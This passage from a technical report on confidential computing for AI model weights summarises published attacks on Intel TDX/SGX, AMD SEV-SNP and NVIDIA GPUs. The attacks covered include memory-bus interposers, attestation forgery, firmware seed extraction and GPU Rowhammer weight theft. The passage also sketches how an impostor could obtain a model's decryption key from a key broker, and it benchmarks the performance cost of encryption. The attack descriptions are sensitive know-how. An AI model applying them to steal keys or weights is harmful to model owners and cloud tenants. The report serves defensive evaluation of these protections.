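CENSUS also found that users must trust Intel with more than its firmware. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could in theory sign a false report that passes every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely and was more concerned about customers who accept the result from Intel's attestation service without comparing it with the original report. During testing, CENSUS found an apparently innocent bug in the service and reported it to Intel.

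### NVIDIA's response

The IBM and Ohio State researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. NVIDIA does not seem to have published a response. None of the eight researchers appears in the 2022 to 2026 entries of NVIDIA's public list of people who reported security problems. That does not mean NVIDIA ignored the findings, since the list mostly covers flaws with an official vulnerability number, and the company may regard visible queue headers as an acceptable part of the design.

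At least one part of the design has changed. Older drivers signed memory-scrubbing commands with a key also used for other work, while newer ones have two keys reserved for scrubbing. The driver signs the commands with one of these. The other is an encryption key that was unused when the researchers looked, so they suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later. Nothing links the change to their report, since they had already described it in the 2025 version.

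Customers may not be able to install such improvements straight away. When CENSUS tried driver version 565 instead of 550, the version specified in the deployment guide, the virtual machine crashed.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

The findings are most likely to apply to Blackwell where it keeps Hopper's design. The revised study cites the notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, in which both generations still move data only through staging buffers. Queue headers and completion signals could therefore still be visible on a B200, although someone would have to check. Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026, but *The Serialized Bridge*, a June 2026 performance study of Blackwell, leaves direct access between GPUs and confidential virtual machines to future work.

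Blackwell also has other features that the H100 study did not cover. On servers with B300 GPUs, the host can divide the GPUs into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight that share the same NVLink switches. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives all the GPUs to one customer, so customers don't share switches. *The Serialized Bridge* lists what a B300 customer can verify: the processor's evidence, the GPU's mode and ready state, and whatever switch state is visible from inside the virtual machine. The host still manages the switches, so researchers would need to test whether it can interfere with the isolation between two customers.

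Results can also go out of date within a GPU generation, because part of the firmware comes with the driver and changes with it. Repeating the register scan on a B300 would be fairly easy and would show whether the number of readable locations had grown or shrunk from 1,042. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink would be harder to inspect with the same methods, because traffic between GPUs does not pass through the shared memory that the researchers read on the H100.

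## Attack experiments: what physical and software attacks have broken

The researchers who inspected NVIDIA's confidential GPUs recovered no keys or weights, but attacks on the main processor have gone further. The example model's data key and decrypted weights pass through that processor's memory on their way to the GPUs. The key broker releases the key only because the processor has signed a report about itself.

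The most important attack here is TEE.fail, which a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed in October 2025. The team put an interposer between a server's main processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing through.

### Why encrypted memory gives away repeated values

Processors with TDX or SEV-SNP encrypt a confidential virtual machine's data before writing it to memory. The result depends on three inputs:

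ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

This encryption is deterministic, meaning that writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key stays the same. Suppose a program keeps a "yes" or a "no" at one address, and the interposer records 7F3A for one and C081 for the other. An observer who learns once that 7F3A means "yes" can read every later answer without the key.

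Intel's earlier technology, SGX, protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. It originally ran on PC processors and avoided this problem by varying the encryption with every write, so a second "yes" was encrypted differently from the first. *Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel dropped this variation on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

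An observer can't read a model's weights this way. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold sixteen one-byte weights and take about 3 × 10³⁸ different values. To identify the weights in a block, the observer would need to have seen the same sixteen weights encrypted at the same address before, and to know what they were.

A cryptographic key is an easier target. To sign a message, a program repeatedly picks from a small set of values, and each choice depends on a few bits of its secret key. The researchers recovered the whole key by recognising which value the program had picked each time.

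### What TEE.fail recovered

Earlier work put the cost of equipment for monitoring a server's memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs to control the server's operating system, partly because the equipment can monitor only one memory channel, while a server needs about 16 channels before Intel's protections will switch on.

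On Intel processors, SGX and TDX attestation both rely on a certification key that a small Intel-signed program holds for each machine. Researchers needed only one signing operation to extract this key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a system with all current security fixes. Anyone with the key can sign a valid attestation report about any software on any computer, including one with no protection.

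AMD had already tried to block attacks of this type with ciphertext hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 server processors that stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature does not stop an interposer, which reads the signals on the wires. The researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL library running inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to a program, so this result is narrower than the one on Intel, where the stolen key authenticates the whole processor.

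The researchers used their forged TDX reports against dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX, and presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without any protection. The researchers did not break into an NVIDIA GPU to do this.

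Guarding Intel's certification key better would not be enough, because attackers can also take keys directly from the programs SGX protects. In another experiment, the researchers took a private key from the SGX program of Secret Network, a blockchain system, and used it to obtain a master key shared by all the computers that validate the network's transactions. A virtual machine waiting for the example model's data key holds a private transport key, which is a similar target.

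### An impostor at the key broker

A thief could use a forged report to get the example model's data key. The thief buys one Intel server, extracts its certification key in private, and contacts the key broker from an ordinary computer, claiming to be a confidential virtual machine. The forged report contains the broker's nonce, the measurements of the approved inference software and the thief's own transport key. A real confidential GPU elsewhere, perhaps rented, supplies the GPU evidence. The broker finds valid signatures and the expected measurements, so it encrypts the data key for the thief.

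That key decrypts any stolen copy of the encrypted weights, so the thief never needs physical access to the owner's servers. Tying the GPU evidence to the virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the approved software is supposed to check that link, and the thief is only pretending to run that software.

Chuang and colleagues attacked applications and did not try this on a broker that guards weights. But brokers rely on the same reports, and a broker that accepts any genuine, fully updated Intel processor would have no grounds to refuse.

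The connection to the broker is another weak point. Many systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on "diversion" attacks, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a compromised one. As with the forged report, the client checks which software is at the other end but not which machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attacks. The flaw affects Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

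### From DDR4 to DDR5

TEE.fail grew out of WireTap, an attack that some of the same researchers had published a few weeks earlier. Intel describes WireTap as a passive interposer that builds a dictionary matching ciphertexts to known data. It worked on servers with older DDR4 memory and could expose SGX attestation keys.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also worked on DDR4, but it changed the traffic instead of only recording it. The interposer cost about $50. It behaved normally during the server's start-up checks, then silently redirected protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker could then freely read and write SGX memory, and corrupt or replay encrypted memory on AMD's SEV-SNP.

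*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. Its own passive attack also works on the newer fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended active attacks to DDR5 with an interposer that runs at full memory speed and uses $159 worth of parts.

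The DDRop attack drops memory writes that the attacker chooses. When the processor updates a value, the old ciphertext stays in memory, and the processor later decrypts it and accepts it as current. Neither Intel's nor AMD's current server design guarantees freshness, which means that a read returns the last value written.

On Intel TDX, the researchers dropped writes that should have cleared a table of memory addresses, which gave their own virtual machine access to any part of the server's memory. They then switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status did not change. If the victim were loading the example model, that memory would contain the data key and the weights on their way to the GPUs.

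DDRop can also forge attestation without stealing a key. The researchers launched their own virtual machine and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one, and the processor then signed the false measurement. TDX's stronger, optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents the debug-mode attack but not this forgery. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

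### "Out of scope" in three settings

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel also still excludes physical attacks, and it told the researchers that a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) could not alter the memory encryption. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

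A vendor may still release fixes for a physical attack that it considers out of scope. In August 2026, AMD disclosed a physical attack on the security processor inside its chips (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026). It called the attack out of scope but listed firmware fixes anyway. Interposer attacks are different because they exploit a weakness in the memory encryption hardware of every chip already sold.

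The interposer attacks also defeat NVIDIA's stated goal of preventing such a device on the main processor's memory from leaking data. How much this matters to a model's owner depends on where the servers are.

In a guarded data centre, the vendors' answer is reasonable. Far more people can log in to a cloud company's servers than can physically open them, and confidential computing still protects the weights from people who can only log in. But the owner of the weights still has to trust the company's guards and technicians, although the technology is meant to reduce the need to trust that company. DDRop needs only one brief visit to the hardware, and the attacker can do everything else remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that rogue technicians, someone tampering with equipment in transit, or authorities with legal powers could get that access.

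Guards can't stop the impostor, who attacks a different machine somewhere else, so the broker has to accept only processors known to be inside the guarded building. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) presents a way to do this. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the manufacturer's certificates. The data centre's operator signs a certificate for each of its processors that also contains the identifier, and the broker checks that the two match. A stolen attestation key doesn't defeat the check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In Sakurai's tests on Intel systems, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds.

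Intel has a similar mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use their own attestation keys. Each mechanism works only with its manufacturer's processors. Chuang and colleagues also recommend lists of approved processors, and say that several blockchain projects are adopting them. Such a list would probably be the cheapest way for the example model's owner to protect against TEE.fail.

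A colocation site rents space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. The owner of the servers can record every processor's identifier before delivery, so an impostor is no harder to exclude than in a cloud data centre. The weakness is that the landlord's staff, contractors and other tenants' technicians all work near the machines, while the owner of the servers may rarely visit.

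Locked cages and cameras help guard against interposers. Fitting one also normally requires shutting the server down to remove a memory module, so the broker could withhold the key after an unexplained restart until someone trusted has looked inside. That would not catch an interposer fitted before the server arrived. Declaring these attacks out of scope leaves the server owner to deal with them, and in this setting the owner controls only part of the site.

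When a model runs on the premises of a customer its owner distrusts, excluding physical attacks from the threat model removes much of the protection the owner wanted. The customer controls the hypervisor, can open the case, and has as much time as an attack needs. A list of approved processors doesn't help, because the customer's own processors have to be on it. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, so it doesn't cover a customer who owns them.

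NVIDIA's reference architecture and OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest are meant for this setting. They still stop a curious administrator from copying the weights as ordinary files, and they force a dishonest customer to mount a deliberate hardware attack, which would be hard to explain in court. If the customer is willing to do that, the published experiments give the owner no reason to rely on today's Intel processors and only slightly more reason to rely on AMD's.

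### Software attacks on confidential virtual machines

A software attack doesn't require physical access to the server, so it is more dangerous than a physical attack in a guarded data centre. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against a malicious hypervisor, so vendors can't dismiss software attacks as out of scope as easily as physical ones, and they have usually patched the flaws.

StackWarp, which researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed in January 2026, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It lets a malicious host interfere with a protected virtual machine by running code alongside it on the same processor core. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature and ran their own code in the virtual machine's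 kernel.

An attacker who got that far on the example model's server might not need to attack the GPUs, because the driver runs in the same kernel and can copy the weights back out of GPU memory. The CISPA team did not try this. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025. Operators who can't install them yet can turn off hyperthreading, the feature that lets two programs share a core.

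Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, defeats SEV-SNP while the server starts. AMD's processors keep a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The researchers modified the motherboard firmware, which the operator controls, to stop the security processor from setting up that table, yet the system still reported a successful start. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time. It let the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

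In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), AMD rated the severity of Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10, a score based on no loss of confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which the host could decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The fixes for AMD's main server processors came out in November and December 2025, before the disclosure in April 2026.

A model's owner can also verify that the operator has installed these patches. On AMD's EPYC 9005 series, for example, patched firmware reports a security version of at least 5, so the broker can refuse any processor that reports a lower version. AMD offers a similar check for an older flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode.

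XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another attack on the same part of the processor. A malicious host can divert the security processor's reads and writes to a device the host controls, so that the start-up checks pass while critical memory protections remain unset. The host can then read and modify a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. Two such attacks within six months suggest that the design may contain more mistakes than the one the Fabricked patch fixed.

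### When a patch doesn't help

AMD designed SEV-SNP to recover from flaws in its firmware. Each processor has a secret root seed, which the chip hashes repeatedly to make a different attestation secret for every firmware version. Hashing the secret for version 8 gives the secret for version 7, but the hash can't be reversed, so old, flawed firmware can't be passed off as a newer version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got around this with a software-only attack that extracts the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They first used a known flaw to run their own code on the security processor under old firmware. They then exploited a weakness in the fuses that store the seed, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including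 future ones.

A malicious operator can reinstall firmware from before AMD's 2021 update, extract the seed once, and claim to be up to date from then on. No update can prevent this, because code fixed permanently in the chip accepts the old firmware. AMD sees no need to act. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, it calls the first stage a legacy attack that the 2021 update made impossible, and it told Shen and Qin that the second stage depends on the first. This reasoning holds only for servers that always run new firmware.

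For an owner who distrusts the operator, Shen and Qin have the better argument. The simplest defence is a broker policy that refuses all Milan processors, the only generation on which they demonstrated the attack.

Other attacks infer information without reading the protected memory directly. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises a study in which a host traced the memory accesses of Intel TDX virtual machines in fine detail, and AMD's *SNPeek* describes a toolkit for similar measurements on AMD processors. AMD considers these techniques already known and outside what SEV-SNP is designed to prevent. The techniques threaten users' data and short keys more than they threaten model weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

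### Rowhammer reaches the GPU

Memory cells store bits as electrical charges. If a program accesses one row of cells fast enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have studied it in main memory for more than a decade. On GPUs, it initially seemed useful only for damaging a model's accuracy.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used it to steal a model from an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. An ordinary program gained access to all of the GPU's memory by flipping bits in the tables that decide which parts each program may use. In about a minute and a half, it copied the weights, about 16 GB, of a language model that another program was running on the same GPU.

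At that rate, copying the 80 GB on one of the example model's GPUs would take seven and a half minutes. But the conditions would be different. The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, and Lin and colleagues knew of no Rowhammer attack on the HBM in large AI accelerators. They had turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits. Two cloud companies also turned it off by default on such cards. In the experiment, the attacker could already run programs on the victim's GPU. All eight of the example model's GPUs belong to one confidential virtual machine, so an attacker would first have to get code running inside it.

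Two other teams published GPU attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, at about the same time. GDDRHammer caused an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank on an RTX 6000, 64 times as many as an attack from the year before, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. GeForge gave the attacker full control of the host computer, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

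NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC, which can slow this type of card by up to 10%. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC only slows the newer attacks. Lin and colleagues found that ECC blocks GPUBreach in its current form, but they expect that an attacker who could flip three or more bits together might get past it. NVIDIA told them that it may update its Rowhammer notice, which already lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected.

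| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker obtained | Fixable on existing hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to a DDR4 server | SGX attestation keys | No |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of SEV-SNP memory | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a DDR5 server and control of its software | Intel attestation keys; a program's signing keys on AMD | No, but a list of approved processors keeps out impostors |
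| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit to a DDR5 server and control of its software | Memory of a TDX virtual machine; forged TDX measurements | Partly, with TDX's stronger integrity mode |
| StackWarp (2026) | Control of the host | An RSA key and code execution inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine | Yes, with microcode from 2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host and its firmware | SEV-SNP memory and forged attestation | Yes, with firmware from late 2025 |
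| Mior (2026) | Control of the host | SEV-SNP memory or forged attestation | Probably, since AMD fixed Fabricked in firmware |
| Seed extraction on Milan (2026) | Control of the host and its firmware | The root secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys | No, but a broker can refuse Milan processors |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A program on the same GPU, with ECC off | About 16 GB of weights from an ordinary GPU | Mostly, by turning on ECC |

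### Has anyone read weights from a confidential GPU?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that directly reads model weights from a GPU in confidential mode. GPUBreach comes closest, having copied real weights from the memory of a GPU in ordinary mode. Lin and colleagues list the attack's effect under confidential computing as "Unknown".

The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that the GPU's protection is strong. To test it properly, researchers need expensive servers on which they can act as a dishonest operator, and they have less reason to try while the main processor is easier to attack.

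## Performance measurements: what encrypted loading and serving cost

Confidential mode slows a GPU server once while it loads the weights, then slightly at every step of generating an answer. Most of the recent measurements come from companies that sell the technology. One such company, Confidential AI, published *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid) in August 2026. The paper compares the same workloads with and without protection on one server with B200 GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's use of Intel's TDX.

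### Loading the example model

All the weights reach a GPU through the encrypted staging buffer. Khan and colleagues put the speed of this route at about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Only one processor core at a time does the encryption for a GPU, and they saw no gain from using more threads, which are parallel strands of one program. For the example model, this gives

80 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 8 seconds per GPU.

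The eight GPUs can load in parallel, so all 640 GB could be loaded in 8 seconds if the rest of the server keeps up. Without protection, the study measured 51.6 GB per second, a rate that would load one GPU's 80 GB in 1.6 seconds.

The rate depends heavily on the software. Khan and colleagues also report a transfer test that reached only 3.5 GB per second, which would lengthen the load to 23 seconds. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang of Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit, measured 11.3 GB per second on a B300 when a program used a single CUDA context, roughly one session between a program and the GPU. With several processes, each with its own context, they reached 34.2 GB per second. Adding threads to one context doesn't help because they share the same few encrypted channels. But opening eight contexts took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9, so a program that does this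 during every load can lose most of the time it saves.

Programmers usually put data for a GPU in "pinned" memory, which is normally faster because the operating system does not move it and the GPU can fetch it directly. Verma and Drean (2026), who work for Tinfoil, found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that pinned memory became slower than ordinary memory in confidential mode on a B300. They don't know why, but guess that NVIDIA has not optimised the pinned route.

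| Measurement | Normal rate (GB/s) | Confidential rate (GB/s) | Normal time for 80 GB | Confidential time for 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, transfer test (Khan and colleagues) | 51.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 s | 23 s |
| B200, general figure (Khan and colleagues) | 51.6 | about 10 | 1.6 s | 8 s |
| B300, one context (Yin and Wang) | 55.5 | 11.3 | 1.4 s | 7 s |
| B300, several processes (Yin and Wang) | 55.6 | 34.2 | 1.4 s | 2.3 s |
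| B300, pinned memory (Verma and Drean) | 55.7 | 4 to 11 | 1.4 s | 7 to 20 s |
| B300, ordinary memory (Verma and Drean) | 19.2 | 15.0 | 4.2 s | 5.3 s |

Complete loading programs can be much slower than these transfer tests. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, into a confidential B300. The default loader of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, took 287 seconds. Their own loader, which opens its contexts in advance, took 8.4 seconds at best. At the same rates, an 80 GB model would take about six minutes with the default loader and 11 seconds with theirs.

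Yin and Wang call this a 34-fold slowdown, but they ran both loaders in confidential mode and give no unprotected time for the default one. Their comparison therefore measures how much a better loader helps, not how much encryption slows loading. An RTX PRO 6000 also took 287 seconds, so the software was probably the bottleneck.

### What the eight seconds leave out

Khan and colleagues did not time the steps before the transfer, the first of which is reading the file. Storage would have to deliver 80 GB per second to supply eight GPUs at 10 GB per second each. When NVIDIA tested its Model Streamer, a tool for loading weights quickly, a 15 GB model took between 4.9 and 14.3 seconds to load from different kinds of AWS storage, without confidential computing. At those rates, 640 GB would take between three and a half and ten minutes. A large AI server should have faster storage than the small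 cloud machine in that test, but the encrypted link to the GPU could easily be faster still.

The virtual machine also has to decrypt the file. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting models on small Arm devices, reports 0.9 seconds to decrypt 8 GB. At that rate, the same device would need 72 seconds for 640 GB. The B300 server that Yin and Wang used has 172 processor cores, so it should decrypt the file much faster.

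To check that nobody has altered the weights, the software must also hash them. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) compared loading with and without this check over 12 restarts. The median time was 6.2 seconds with the check and 5.6 seconds without it, but the uncertainty ranged from 10% faster to 30% slower, so the experiment does not establish that the check slows loading.

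Attestation happens once, at startup. NVIDIA says it adds no delay to individual requests but does not say how long it takes. On B300 servers, the operator's software also has to activate a group of GPUs for the customer, which took 10 to 20 seconds in Yin and Wang's tests, longer than the encrypted transfer. A full start of the example model probably takes minutes, with or without encryption, compared with hours for passing the weights through an HSM.

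### When loading time matters

If an operator loads the example model once a week and leaves it running, even a six-minute load takes up only 0.06% of the week.

Loading time matters more to an operator who adds servers when traffic rises, because users wait until the new ones are ready. It also matters after a crash or a restart for a security patch. With OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a missed renewal could force a server to load its model again.

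Confidential mode slows serving most for operators who keep swapping models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 among three models of 16 to 27 GB, loading each one when enough requests for it had arrived. The GPU handled 45 to 70% more requests without confidential mode than with it. It answered 70% of requests within 40 seconds without confidential mode, compared with 50% with it. With an 80-second limit, it answered more than 90% in both modes.

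Once a model was in memory, both modes processed requests equally fast. The whole difference came from loading, and even the unprotected GPU spent less than half its time on inference. An operator with many small, rarely used models would see this slowdown, but the example model fills a whole server and would not normally share it with other models.

### The cost of each command

After loading, the weights stay in GPU memory, where confidential mode barely affects the speed of arithmetic. Yin and Wang ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300 and found a 0.1% difference. Khan and colleagues report that the mode does not increase power use, and it takes up only 700 MB of each B200's memory.

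The delays come from communication. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the main processor sends the GPU many small programs, called kernels. In confidential mode, each submission took about 12 microseconds longer on the B200. That is negligible once, but in one of Khan and colleagues' tests vLLM made about 185 submissions per step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

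The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds per step, close to the prediction. The model was small and the GPU was answering eight requests at once, so a normal step took only 4.51 milliseconds. The delay made each step 51% longer and cut output by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Some studies report the extra time and others the lost output, which makes the same result look different. If the GPU answers more requests at once, each step contains more arithmetic, and the fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the step's time.

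Software can avoid most submissions by using CUDA graphs to record a sequence of kernels once and then replay it with a single command. In an artificial test where one graph covered the whole step, the slowdown shrank to 4%. In that vLLM test, 185 submissions remained because the software split the sequence at every attention layer.

A second delay comes at the end of each step, when the GPU sends back the new token. Serving software normally prepares the next step while this copy runs. In confidential mode, the program must wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU runs out of work. With SGLang, another open-source serving program, Khan and colleagues saw the GPU's utilisation fall from 74% to 57% and its output by 39% when it answered 64 requests at once. Moving the wait to a separate thread avoids this. With that change and some related patches, the drop in output on a larger model was within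 the noise for most settings and 6.5% in the worst case.

Yin and Wang tried a simpler remedy, a vLLM setting that turns off the overlap. In confidential mode, the setting raised a B300's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Without confidential mode, it lowered output from 4,522 to 4,153. They describe the remaining slowdown from confidential mode as about 1%, which is right if the setting is used in both cases. But an operator without confidential mode would leave the overlap on, and confidential mode is 9% slower than that.

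They also wrote a patch that moves the waiting to another thread. In their table, the patch reached 92% of the unprotected speed, which recovers about half of the gap, although they say in the abstract that it recovers up to 92% of the gap. They ran most of the B300 tests only once, and had to return the hardware before they could repeat this one.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers, guesses several tokens ahead and then has the main model check them together. This requires more exchanges between the processor and GPU, which adds to the overhead of confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding roughly tripled that overhead on a single Blackwell GPU, to about 70%.

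### Traffic between GPUs

The example model's eight GPUs would usually share the work through tensor parallelism, in which each GPU calculates part of every layer's result and the GPUs then add the parts together. If one GPU calculates 3 and another calculates 5, both need the sum, 8, before they can start the next layer.

On Blackwell, these exchanges cross encrypted NVLink. In Khan and colleagues' test on four B200s, the adding operation slowed from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of 16%, although their table lists it as 10%. Small messages slowed more, as their delay rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

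Verma and Drean measured 10 to 15 extra microseconds per exchange on the B300 and 9 to 13 on the H200, which doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, so encryption may not be the main reason for the extra time. They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect.

NVLink switches can normally add up the GPUs' partial results. In Blackwell's confidential mode, the switches are outside the trusted boundary and handle only encrypted data, so the GPUs have to exchange the partial results and add them up, which takes time they could spend running the model. Hopper's switches are inside the boundary and can still do the addition.

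Software adapted to these conditions can keep the performance loss small. Khan and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Performance fell by 3.6% in one set of repeated runs and 2.8% in another. On four GPUs it fell by 1.5%, and the four still produced 94% as much text as the eight. The example model can be split over fewer GPUs only if each has more memory, so an owner with B300s could consider it.

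The 1 to 3% loss that Khan and colleagues report applies to long answers. In the same setup, the loss was 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long. Most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. A chatbot that writes reports would lose close to 1 to 3%, but a service that reads long documents and answers "yes" or "no" could lose much more.

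### Comparing the published figures

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal for a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server. Its table shows output falling by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and the length of the prompts. The average drop over all 14 settings is 3.9%, so "about 96%" would have been a fairer summary. The table also omits the wait before the first token, although NVIDIA lists it among the things it measured. Heavy encrypted traffic while the model processes the prompt would lengthen this wait.

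| Test | Hardware | Software | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | One B200 | Standard SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| Khan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | Adapted SGLang | About 0 to 6.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | Eight B200s | Adapted SGLang | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang, Qwen3.6-27B | One B300 | Standard vLLM | 21% |
| Yin and Wang, Qwen3.6-27B | One B300 | vLLM with overlap off | 9% |
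| Verma and Drean, Kimi K2.6 | Eight B300s | Standard vLLM | 30 to 48% |
| NVIDIA, Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | Adapted SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% |

NVIDIA, Confidential AI, Phala and Tinfoil all have a commercial reason to report small performance losses, so the large losses they report are more convincing than the small ones. But their results follow the same pattern, with large losses for standard software and single-digit losses for adapted software in most settings. NVIDIA helped write the adaptations and used them in its own benchmark, so a customer who installs a standard version may see larger losses than NVIDIA reported.

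Results from the Hopper generation look better for standard software but are mainly of historical interest. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported a performance loss of under 7% for typical inference. Chrapek and colleagues found a loss of 4 to 8% on a single H100 running Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the loss shrank as the GPU's workload increased.

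Chrapek and colleagues also ran the model entirely on Intel processors. With TDX or SGX, throughput fell by less than 10% and each token took up to 20% longer. For small jobs, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the protected processor. The processor's cost advantage disappeared with larger batches or longer prompts. A model of the example's size would also be slow on processors alone. Intel provided hardware for the study.

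The relative slowdown has grown as GPUs have become faster, because the delay for each command stays roughly the same or grows while the arithmetic takes less time. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that one workload lost about 10% of its output on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. If this trend continues, NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, which none of these studies tested, will depend even more on adapted software unless its hardware shortens the delays.

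### Training

Protection during training matters to owners who train their models on rented machines. Khan and colleagues trained two models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s. With protection on, each step took 13% longer for one model and 11% longer for the other, almost entirely because of traffic between the GPUs. With 8-bit numbers, the first model's slowdown rose to 24%, because the arithmetic got faster but the traffic didn't.

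Verma and Drean measured larger losses of 18 to 32% on H200s and B300s. The largest losses came from LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same communication. The two studies used different models and training software, so their results don't contradict each other, but an owner should test the intended setup before relying on the 10% figure.

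Both are far better than an earlier estimate. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs with trusted execution took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the worst case to three times as long. The researchers seem to have emulated the encryption between GPUs, so their result is weak evidence about the speed of Blackwell's built-in hardware.

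Frontier models train on many servers, and the eight-GPU results do not cover the network between servers. Normally, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. Khan and colleagues report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processors and the staging buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 servers, against 40 GB per second normally. This restriction also affects large inference services that read prompts on one server and write answers on another. Khan and colleagues did not measure how much performance such a service would lose.

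### Whether cost still explains slow adoption

Loss of speed is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential GPUs for a model that fits in one server. An operator who loses 3% of output needs about 3% more GPUs to serve the same users. A 35% loss would require 54% more, which most operators would reject. The difference between these losses comes mainly from software, and much of the software needed to keep the loss small already exists.

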